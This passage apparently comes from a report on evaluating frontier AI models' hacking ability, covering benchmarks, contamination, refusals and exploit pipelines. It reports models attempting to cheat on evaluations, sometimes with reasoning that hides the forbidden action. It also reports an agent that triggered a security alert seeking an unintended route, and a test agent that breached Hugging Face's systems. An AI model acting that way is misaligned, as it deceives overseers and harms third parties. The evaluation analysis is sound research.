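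*MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a harder test because it uses problems that the untrained model fails to solve in 1,024 attempts. It measures the share of these problems that the model solves after training, with the same number of attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved a modest share, and models trained to imitate a more capable teacher solved many more. The two groups also differed in other parts of their training, so it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the training method.

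A model that fails a task 1,024 times probably has a success rate below about 0.3%, but it could still be able to solve the task. If a trained version solves it, training may have made the model more reliable at something it would already have managed once in 10,000 attempts. A task can therefore be called beyond a model only for a given number of attempts, and that number should depend on how many someone could realistically make.

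### What is different about hacking tasks?

Hacking tasks could provide better evidence than mathematics because a flag is almost impossible to guess. They also involve many rounds of interaction with a computer, which Yue and colleagues suggest may be necessary for reinforcement learning to produce new strategies. But the security studies have used too few attempts to settle the question. Muzsai and colleagues' large gain in pass@8 on cryptography puzzles, for example, doesn't show whether the untrained model would have caught up after several hundred attempts.

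On long tasks, a model that has only become more reliable at each step can appear to have learned new skills. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model completes each step half the time. If one failure ends the attempt, the model will complete the whole attack about once in 4 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete the attack in 19% of attempts, even though it has learned no new steps.

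This calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can retry a failed step. But cost also limits repeated attempts. At AISI's price of about $85 for a full run on The Last Ones with Claude Opus, 256 attempts would cost nearly $22,000. An attacker on a live network may get only one attempt. The finding that an untrained model could succeed in principle is therefore more useful for short puzzles that an attacker can repeat privately than for long attacks.

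### Successive generations of models

McFadyen and colleagues measured how their ten models differed in reach, reliability and efficiency on AISI's CTF tasks. As before, a task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts.

For each measure, they fitted an equation of the form

y = α + βg + γd + δgd

where y is the outcome, g is the model's release date and d is how easy the task is, based on the typical success rate across models. They scaled the dates so that the time from the oldest model, o3 (April 2025), to the newest, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), equals 1. They also centred both variables on their averages, so β is the estimated change over that year for a task of average difficulty.

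| Measure | Outcome y | β | Estimated change from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 if the task is within reach, otherwise 0 | +0.488 | 49 points more likely to be within reach |
| Reliability | Success rate on tasks within reach | +0.218 | 22 points higher, or about one more success in five attempts |
| Efficiency | Logarithm (base 10) of output tokens per solved task | −0.599 | About a quarter as many output tokens |

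The last figure comes from 10^−0.599, which is about 0.25. The cost of solving a task doesn't necessarily fall to a quarter, because agents usually read far more tokens than they write. The comparison also covers different tasks for different models, since newer models solve harder ones. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the coefficient was −0.396, or about 40% as many output tokens.

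The gains in reach came mainly on harder tasks (δ = −0.760). The estimated gain is about 72 points (0.488 + 0.760 × 0.3) for a task with a typical success rate 30 points below average, and about 26 points for a task 30 points above average. Older models could already solve most of the easy tasks, which left less room for improvement.

These results can be reconciled with the view that progress comes mostly from reliability, because McFadyen and colleagues define reach much more strictly than the argument about many attempts does. An older model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has only an 8% chance of solving a task at least twice in five tries. For a newer model that succeeds in 60% of attempts, the chance is 91%. This would probably count as a gain in reach, although the older model would almost certainly have solved the task within 50 attempts. The +0.488 is therefore good evidence that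 newer models can solve more tasks in a few attempts, but it can't show that the older models lacked the skills.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It orders models by release date, but models released at different times may also differ in size, in the text and example responses used to train them, and in the amount of reinforcement learning. The ten models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, are not versions of one model before and after reinforcement learning. To measure this effect, an evaluator would have to start from the same model and change only the reinforcement learning.

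### More attempts or more training on a small budget

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve a single model with less than $36 of computation (8 hours on one H100 GPU). The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside information.

Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct solved 58% of 36 puzzles from InterCode-CTF on a single try, with up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt. The table shows what the model could achieve within the budget.

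| Use of the budget | What 8 GPU-hours bought |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts of up to 20 rounds | Up to 33 attempts per puzzle |
| Repeated attempts of up to 50 rounds | 5 attempts per puzzle |
| Prompt refinement | Up to 15 attempts, with a revised prompt after each failure |
| Self-training | A retrained model and up to 3 further attempts |

Prompt refinement worked best. After each failure, the model reviewed its attempt and wrote a short note on what to stop doing and what to try next. This note became part of the next prompt. At best, the agent solved over 81% of the puzzles, more than 40% above the baseline. Simply repeating attempts also helped a lot, but prompt refinement needed fewer attempts for the same result, probably because the agent was less likely to repeat a failed approach.

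This result suggests that pass@k may understate a model's reach. Independent attempts all start from the same prompt, so they may miss solutions that the model could find by learning from its failures. If a trained model beats its untrained version at large k, part of its lead might therefore come from strategies that a better prompt could also have produced in the untrained model.

For self-training, Wei and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They ran the agent once on 54 other puzzles and trained the model on its 33 successful attempts. After five passes through these examples, the model did better on the test puzzles at every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, it had a higher pass@1 on the puzzles that supplied the examples, but its answers were less varied and its pass@k at larger k was lower on both sets of puzzles.

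The drop after ten passes resembles the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, although it came from imitation training. The improvement after five passes is harder to interpret. It may reflect better reliability, since the model learned only from its own successes, but the tests stopped at about ten attempts, too few to settle the question. Each puzzle is also worth nearly 3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

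The fixed budget understates how useful self-training would be to an attacker with many targets. Collecting the examples and training the model took about 6 of the 8 hours, and that time stays the same whether the attacker then faces 36 targets or 36,000. Repeated attempts and prompt refinement take more time with every new target.

They also require targets that an attacker can retry from the same starting point, such as a downloaded program. A login page that locks an account after several failures doesn't allow this. Wei and colleagues judge success on targets that limit retries by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so only reliability counts. To do better on these targets, an attacker has to improve the agent before the attack, by training it or changing its scaffold.

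### Does security skill come from security training?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, the strongest models' hacking ability might come from general training. Anthropic gives this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

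The explanation is plausible because writing an exploit requires many of the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, forming a guess, testing it and fixing what went wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a striking improvement on many benchmarks, so the progress extended beyond security. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned that the model could turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. A model that plans better and makes fewer mistakes over long tasks should improve at this even if it learns few new hacking techniques.

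Some of the improvement looks like greater reliability. In the Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 could just barely do the task, succeeding twice, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more often. Another test suggests that Mythos Preview also gained new abilities. Carlini and colleagues ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash on a five-level scale, with full control of the program at the top. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once at best, while Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten targets. Opus 4.6 might have reached the top level with many more runs, but nothing in its results makes that seem likely.

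Anthropic's account is still the developer's statement, not an experimental result. "Not explicitly trained" is also ambiguous, because a company might avoid rewarding exploits but still train a model to reproduce crashes, repair vulnerabilities or debug low-level code. These tasks would teach much of what an exploit writer needs, and it is unclear whether they should count as security training.

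Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, has published a comparison that is closer to an experiment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The company compared the released model with a version trained with that material, using its own test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

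| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The uncut version scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3 and the released model scored 48 points higher, so most of the improvement did not depend on the removed material. Removing it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this is a weak safeguard. The released model is still far better at exploitation than its predecessor, and anyone who wants a higher score on this test can use the DeepSeek model.

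The effect of the cuts may also be smaller than it appears. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (7, 17, 19 and 18 out of 21), which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The improvement over Kimi K3, from 7 tasks to 17, would still be too large to dismiss as chance.

This comparison is better than one between model generations because the two models share a base. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. The gain must have come from that training. This fits the view that general practice at coding and other agent tasks also improves hacking, although the later training may have included imitation as well as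 reinforcement learning.

This doesn't mean that a model can become good at hacking without any security training. Kimi K3 already solved a third of the tasks, and removing material from K3.1 Pro's later training would not undo what K3 had already learned. Some useful material probably also remained, since an exercise in finding a memory error is hard to distinguish from ordinary debugging. Moonshot could have removed such exercises and kept the ordinary debugging without the model losing much of the skill.

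General ability also seems to matter in the studies of small models. Normann and colleagues' security-trained model mostly failed to exploit the one kind of weakness left out of its training. A larger model without security training exploited it every time. Security training can make a small model cheap and dependable on familiar tasks, but a stronger general model is more likely to handle unfamiliar ones.

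### What laboratories would need to publish

Outsiders can't separate these causes for the best models because the developers control both the training and the earlier versions. Moonshot announced its results in a launch post, not a technical report (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The scores alone don't show how much training material it removed, or whether that material was text, examples to imitate or tasks for reinforcement learning. No comparison of this kind supports Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview. Xiaomi has been more open, since it published the share of security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

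A developer could answer most of this question by comparing the finished model with the version from just before reinforcement learning, both of which it already has. It would run both versions several hundred times on the same hacking tasks, with the same token budget and a prompt suited to each version. If the earlier version eventually solved the same tasks, the training would mainly have improved reliability. The developer would still need a second training run without security tasks to find out whether those tasks caused the improvement.

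## What can make a security score misleading?

A model's score can be too high because the answers were in its training data or because it found a way to pass without doing the task, and too low because it refused the task or the test ended too soon. These errors don't reliably cancel out, since each affects some models far more than others.

### Answers the model already knew

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. BOTS v1, the log-investigation exercise, is at obvious risk because it has been public since 2017. Kassianik and colleagues therefore asked six models its questions without access to the logs, web search or any other tool. They ran the test once with each question alone and once with the official answers to earlier questions added.

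| Model | Question only | With earlier answers | Full agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three models earned at least half the points without seeing any evidence. The most likely explanation is that some models remember published answers, because the other three should also have done well if the questions were easy to guess. But a low score in this test doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination, because a cautious model may decline to name an answer it has no evidence for.

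Subtracting the question-only score from the full score would overcorrect, because GPT-5.5 would probably have found some of the answers in the logs even if it had never seen them before. Still, Fable 5's 88.4% is better evidence of investigative skill than Opus 4.8's 93.9%.

CTF puzzles have a similar problem because players publish write-ups. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models on NYU CTF Bench, whose puzzles date from 2017 to 2023, and on five competitions still in progress, which had no write-ups yet. With three attempts per puzzle, the models solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. Differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap. The competitions have similar difficulty ratings, but the ratings are rough.

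Web access lets an agent find the answers more directly. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a search tool, its score on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The agent used a published solution in 71 logged cases, and in 63 of them it simply copied the flag. Human players also search the web for techniques, so banning search altogether would make the test less realistic.

Contamination is harder to measure when the agent works offline. Lee and colleagues told two models not to use prior knowledge of the puzzle, and the number solved fell from 49 of 360 to 35. They attribute the drop largely to contamination, but they also told the models to rely only on reasoning, which could have discouraged the use of legitimate security knowledge.

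Milner and colleagues traced where agents got 1,056 flags and found only 17 that came from memory or an outside source. In one of these cases, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine, but called the challenge well known and gave the correct flag. This count probably understates contamination, because an agent that remembered the method from a write-up and carried it out would look the same as one that worked out the method itself.

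### Refusals

Refusals lower a model's score but don't measure its skill. The table shows how many of each model's 117 Cybench attempts ended in each outcome, calculated from the percentages in Kassianik and colleagues' main results.

| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
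| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

Fable 5 scored 0% without running any commands. The result measures Anthropic's policy on hacking requests, as applied to this account and this prompt. It is the right number for a customer who wants to know whether the product will do the job, but it would badly underestimate what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

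Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse. It might not have been able to solve the other 106, since it may have refused the harder or more dangerous-looking puzzles. Leaving refusals out of the calculation can therefore overstate ability, while counting them as failures understates it.

The refusal counts are also approximate. The software searches for phrases of apology or inability and for blocks by the provider, so it could count an agent that tried and gave up as one that refused. This might explain a few of GPT-5.5's seven refusals, but not Fable 5's, because Fable 5 never started.

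Access rules can greatly affect scores. In a later set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol's Cybench score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra's from 65.8% to 85.5%, while Luna's fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. This reversed the ranking of the three models. Verification may not be the only cause, because the runs took place on different dates and all three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS v1. But Sol's 78-point gain is very hard to explain without the drop in refusals.

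### Shortcuts

An agent can also get the flag without doing what the task was meant to test, often because of a flaw in the benchmark. Milner and colleagues found that 151 of the flags they traced were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, about nine times as many as came from memory or outside sources.

Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 points and changed the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. This rule is a little too strict, because it also excludes 115 flags that the agents correctly worked out in their reasoning.

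Other shortcuts break the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as trying to reach a task's goal in an unintended way, through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. An automated monitor reviewed the records of five models and found cheating attempts by all five, though none had been told to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

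These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much a score would rise if nobody checked. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them. The monitor probably missed some attempts. Asking the models would not have revealed all of them, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

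The largest measured effect comes from software tasks. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but the resulting figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

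### The rules of the test

A token budget that is too low lowers scores, as the earlier results on The Last Ones showed, but only for models that would have done better with more tokens. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes, tested two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Both models' scores stopped improving before 1 million tokens.

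Telling an agent when its answer is right raises its scores and can make a larger token budget look more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

Best-of-many scoring has an even larger effect. Mayoral-Vilches says that OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 models score CTF tasks by pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt would have a pass@12 of 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Pass@12 is a reasonable way to estimate what a patient attacker could do, but comparing it with another model's single-attempt score would be very unfair.

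A score based on a single attempt per task can be too high or too low. Seah and colleagues tested two models ten times on each of 79 InterCode-CTF tasks, and each model solved about half of the tasks in some attempts but not in others (39 tasks for one model and 45 for the other). Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that repeated attempts could remove, and five more reduced it only a little further.

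Running each task more times doesn't make up for having few tasks. Suppose a model always solved half of the puzzles that might have gone into a 40-task benchmark and always failed the rest. Its score would usually fall between 35% and 65%, depending on which 40 the designers happened to choose, however many times it tried each one.

A security score also depends on the agent software and the state of the test environment. In Milner and colleagues' study of six models, the median model found the flag in 36% of Cybench tasks. Kassianik and colleagues reported results for five of those models, with a median of 73.5% despite a lower spending limit. The two studies used different agent software, and at least some agents in Milner and colleagues' study could not connect to their targets. These differences could explain a gap of this size without any change in the models.

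Even minor settings can noticeably change a score. Seah and colleagues found that a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered one model's InterCode-CTF score from 67.5% to 62.0%. Making that model's output more random cut its score by 39% across the range they tested. A failed connection to the model's provider can also count as a failed task, which lowered MiniMax M3's Cybench score by up to 5 points in Kassianik and colleagues' study.

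These differences are easy to miss in a results table. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes a set of models trained for security, tests its own models and other open models in the same agent software but takes the closed models' scores from their developers. A gap between an open and a closed model in such a table could come from the model, the agent software or the budget.

### Two fair rankings of the same runs

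Two reasonable scoring rules can give different results even when every model has the same tools, tasks and budget. Kassianik and colleagues score BOTS v1 both by competition points, after deductions for hints, and by the share of attempts that end with a correct answer.

| Model | Points | Rank by points | Correct answers out of 93 | Rank by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 1 | 90 | 2 |
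| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 2 | 89 | 3 (tied) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 3 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 4 | 89 | 3 (tied) |

Sol answered one more question correctly than Opus but earned fewer points. Of the 30,900 points available over three rounds, Opus lost 1,900 and Sol lost 2,650. At the average of about 332 points per question, Opus would have lost roughly 1,000 points to its three wrong answers, and Sol roughly 660 to its two. That leaves about 900 points lost to hints for Opus and 2,000 for Sol. This split is an estimate, because the missed questions may have been worth more or less than average.

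Sol therefore probably needed more help to reach its answers. A company whose analysts check every answer and send the agent back after a mistake might prefer the ranking by correct answers, but one that acts on the agent's first answer should prefer the ranking by points. The leaders are one answer apart, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better.

### Benchmarks with no room left at the top

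A benchmark understates the differences between the best models when they solve nearly all of its tasks, as they now do on Cybench. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures in the table above were counted as refusals, so a more skilled model could score higher only by refusing less. Mayoral-Vilches also stopped using whole Cybench challenges because the strongest models solved more than 80% of them given three attempts.

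BOTS v1 has little room left to show improvement if scored by correct answers, since five of the six models in the contamination test are above 93%. AISI's narrow suite of hacking tasks has the same problem, and The Last Ones soon will. METR's software suite has too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

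Tighter rules can spread the scores out again, but they also change what the test measures. On the five-step Cybench subtasks that Mayoral-Vilches uses, his company's largest model scored 56.1% and Mistral Large 4 scored 54.4%, both well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These scores may reflect which models answer quickly more than which can solve hard puzzles when given time.

### What new tasks can fix

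Private tasks keep solutions off the web and out of most training data. This protection is imperfect because evaluators usually have to send the tasks to a developer's servers to test a closed model. Outsiders also can't check whether private tasks are sound, and a faulty task can encourage cheating. In one of AISI's evaluations, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model set off a security alert while looking for another way to succeed.

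Fresh tasks, such as those in live competitions, protect better against contamination, but only until players publish their solutions. Competitions are also short, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Difficulty varies between competitions too, so a lower score in the next one may not mean that a model is worse.

A program can easily generate any number of new tasks, and a model can't pass them by remembering flags that didn't exist when it was trained. But a model can still learn the generator's patterns, as Normann and colleagues' model seems to have done. A thousand variants of Muzsai and colleagues' 50 types of puzzle also give much less evidence than a thousand different puzzles.

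New tasks don't prevent refusals or shortcuts, and they help with saturation only if they are harder. A new puzzle can expose its flag as easily as an old one, so evaluators still have to read the transcripts, or have a monitor read them, to find out how an agent got its answer.

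## Do the gains carry over to real software?

Recent models are clearly much better at turning known flaws in widely used software into working exploits. It is less clear how much better they have become at finding flaws, because companies also started spending far more on the search. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models, so it shows general progress more clearly than the effects of larger token budgets or reinforcement learning.

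### Exploits for known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 are in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). In CyberGym, an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, an agent only has to trigger a flaw. In ExploitGym, the agent is given the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it, and has to develop that input into an exploit that runs code without permission.

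Each test environment generates a new flag and stores it where only a successful attack can reach it, so a model can't have memorised it. A second agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw. Two researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand to compare with this second agent's verdicts. With GPT-5.5 in that role, the verdicts matched all 58 labels, and with Claude Opus 4.6 they matched 56.

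Each model made one attempt per flaw, with a two-hour limit and standard defences turned off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the tasks the models had completed, this time with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Exploits of the assigned flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
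| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 if only attacks on the assigned flaw count, but by 16 if any successful attack counts. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by exploiting other flaws. Usually, the agent had noticed a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. Sometimes it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another. The ability to find other flaws would be very useful to an attacker, but the software versions were old, so some of these flaws may not have been new to the agents.

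The tests with defences on are closer to what an attacker would face. These include placing code and data at random positions in memory, so that an exploit can't rely on knowing where they are. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Mythos Preview still had 45 working exploits, which is 5% of the benchmark, compared with 17% with the defences off.

A perfect score on ExploitGym is impossible because some of its flaws can't be exploited. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code with the defences off. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra security training. That is roughly 70–80% of the estimated maximum, so the benchmark may soon be of little use for comparing the best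 models.

### What did longer attempts add?

Wang and colleagues also gave two models up to six hours per flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. AISI found the same difference between older and newer models on its hacking tasks.

The published overlaps imply that the seven models together exploited 190 of the flaws in the two-hour tests. Adding the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. Some of the 49 extra successes may have come from another attempt rather than more time. Hours are also a rough measure of computation, because an agent spends some of them waiting for programs to compile or run.

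OpenAI also reports that its three GPT-5.6 models did better on ExploitGym as their reasoning increased. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 V8 flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as many tokens. A better model can therefore reach a given result with less computation, even if both models benefit from a larger budget.

On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per attempt, or about $259 per success once failures are included. Opus 4.6 cost less per attempt ($21.76) but more per success (about $1,300). A higher limit doesn't help a model that stops early. Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, often because it had concluded that the flaw couldn't be exploited, and it solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6.

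### What did security training add?

OpenAI's security models are the closest thing to a test of specialised training on real software, but their published scores are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in Wang and colleagues' study and 25.95% in OpenAI's later published results. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports the 25.95% figure and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports only 32.1% for the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber.

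The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, although the announced scores appear to show a decline. OpenAI most likely changed the test set-up between announcements, so scores from different announcements can't be placed on one trend line.

In a single announcement, the security version of GPT-5.5 scored about 13.5 points higher than the general version. The general version of GPT-6 scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the set-up was the same, GPT-6 Cyber scored only about 6 points higher, and most of its ability would have come from the general model.

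Some of these gaps may also come from fewer refusals, since a model that refuses less will score higher even if it has learned nothing new about exploits. OpenAI designed its security models partly to help approved researchers with work that its general models refuse. Wang and colleagues turned off the companies' safety filters for their main tests, but GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used any tools, and the rest made no progress.

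Better exploit writing also doesn't guarantee better results on broader security tasks. OpenAI tested its models on an open-ended task that required finding severe flaws in a project, demonstrating them and writing a good report. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to shorter and less detailed reports, which may be easy to fix.

These comparisons show the combined effect of whatever OpenAI did to turn a general model into a security product. They don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because security training can also include imitation.

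### Do the gains hold for new flaws?

Benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities may overstate performance on new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze.

Contamination could explain part of this difference, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. ExploitBench contains flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected could let an attacker run code, whereas a set of very recent flaws might include more that can't be exploited at all. Even so, 39% is a high success rate against flaws that many users may not have patched.

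An outside evaluation also found a large improvement on real systems. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on ordinary software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The agent has to find flaws as well as exploit them, so this result is better evidence of practical attacking ability than a high score on a test of known flaws.

OpenAI's models have also attacked real software that nobody had assigned to them. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models without their usual safeguards on the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the agent was trying to solve the benchmark.

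### Nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel

The largest published search is OpenAI's study of the Linux kernel, *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026). It describes a pipeline in which agents find flaws, test them, write exploits and propose repairs. It concentrates on local privilege escalation, or going from an ordinary account to full control of a machine.

| Stage | What the agents do | Result |
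|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Scout and analyst agents look for possible flaws | 2,308 candidates |
| Validation | Agents try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment | 1,724 reproduced |
| Exploitability assessment | Agents try to turn the flaw into full control of the machine | 948 working exploits |
| Repair | Agents write a patch | 948 proposed patches |

About 75% of the candidates passed validation. Some of the other 584 may be real flaws that the agents failed to reproduce. The agents then wrote exploits for 55% of the reproduced flaws. A stronger model or a human expert might be able to exploit some of the remaining 776.

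This pipeline automatically checks whether each exploit gains full control of a test machine. The 948 exploits are much stronger evidence than 948 written reports would be, because a language model can easily write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

The total of 948 is not the number of ways to attack a typical Linux machine. Wang and colleagues point out that a kernel's version and settings can greatly change how it behaves, so an exploit that works on one build may need rewriting for another. Many machines also run without the parts of the kernel they don't need. All of these attacks require the attacker to already have some access to the machine.

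People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026). This makes it more likely that the flaws are real, but it leaves roughly 630 that OpenAI can claim to have found first. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) adds that the system used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

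### Better models or more spending?

OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. In the same research harness, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, or 5.7 times as many.

Smaller improvements at several stages could explain the newer model's nearly sixfold lead, because each stage passes its results to the next and the improvements multiply. If, hypothetically, a model found 1.8 times as many real flaws, reproduced 1.8 times the share of them and exploited 1.8 times the share of those, it would produce 1.8³, or about 5.8, times as many exploits. A pipeline can therefore magnify differences that look modest on a benchmark.

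The comparison also changes more than one variable. GPT-6 Cyber is built on a newer general model and has extra security training, and its run may have used a different amount of computation. To measure the effect of training, OpenAI would need to run GPT-6 Astra in the same pipeline with the same budget. To measure the effect of the budget, it would need to count the flaws GPT-6 Cyber had found after each $100,000 or so of spending.

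The run cost $1.2 million in API charges. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives an average of $1,279 per exploit, including the money spent on failures. The total works out to about $700 per reproduced flaw.

API charges cover the model's input and output, but not earlier development runs, the engineers' work designing the pipeline, or the maintainers' work reviewing the patches. The average therefore underestimates the cost of making Linux safer.

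The figure could be too high for an attacker, who needs only one or two exploits that work on the target and has no reason to pay for patches. But it could also be too low, because an attacker starting from nothing would have to build a similar pipeline. OpenAI hadn't released the model at the time of the study and has since offered it only to approved customers, so the attacker couldn't simply buy access.

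### Are models also better at finding flaws?

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

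On newer tests, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was clearly better than GPT-5.5. Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch AI found that they disagreed because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used benchmarks that both models had nearly solved.

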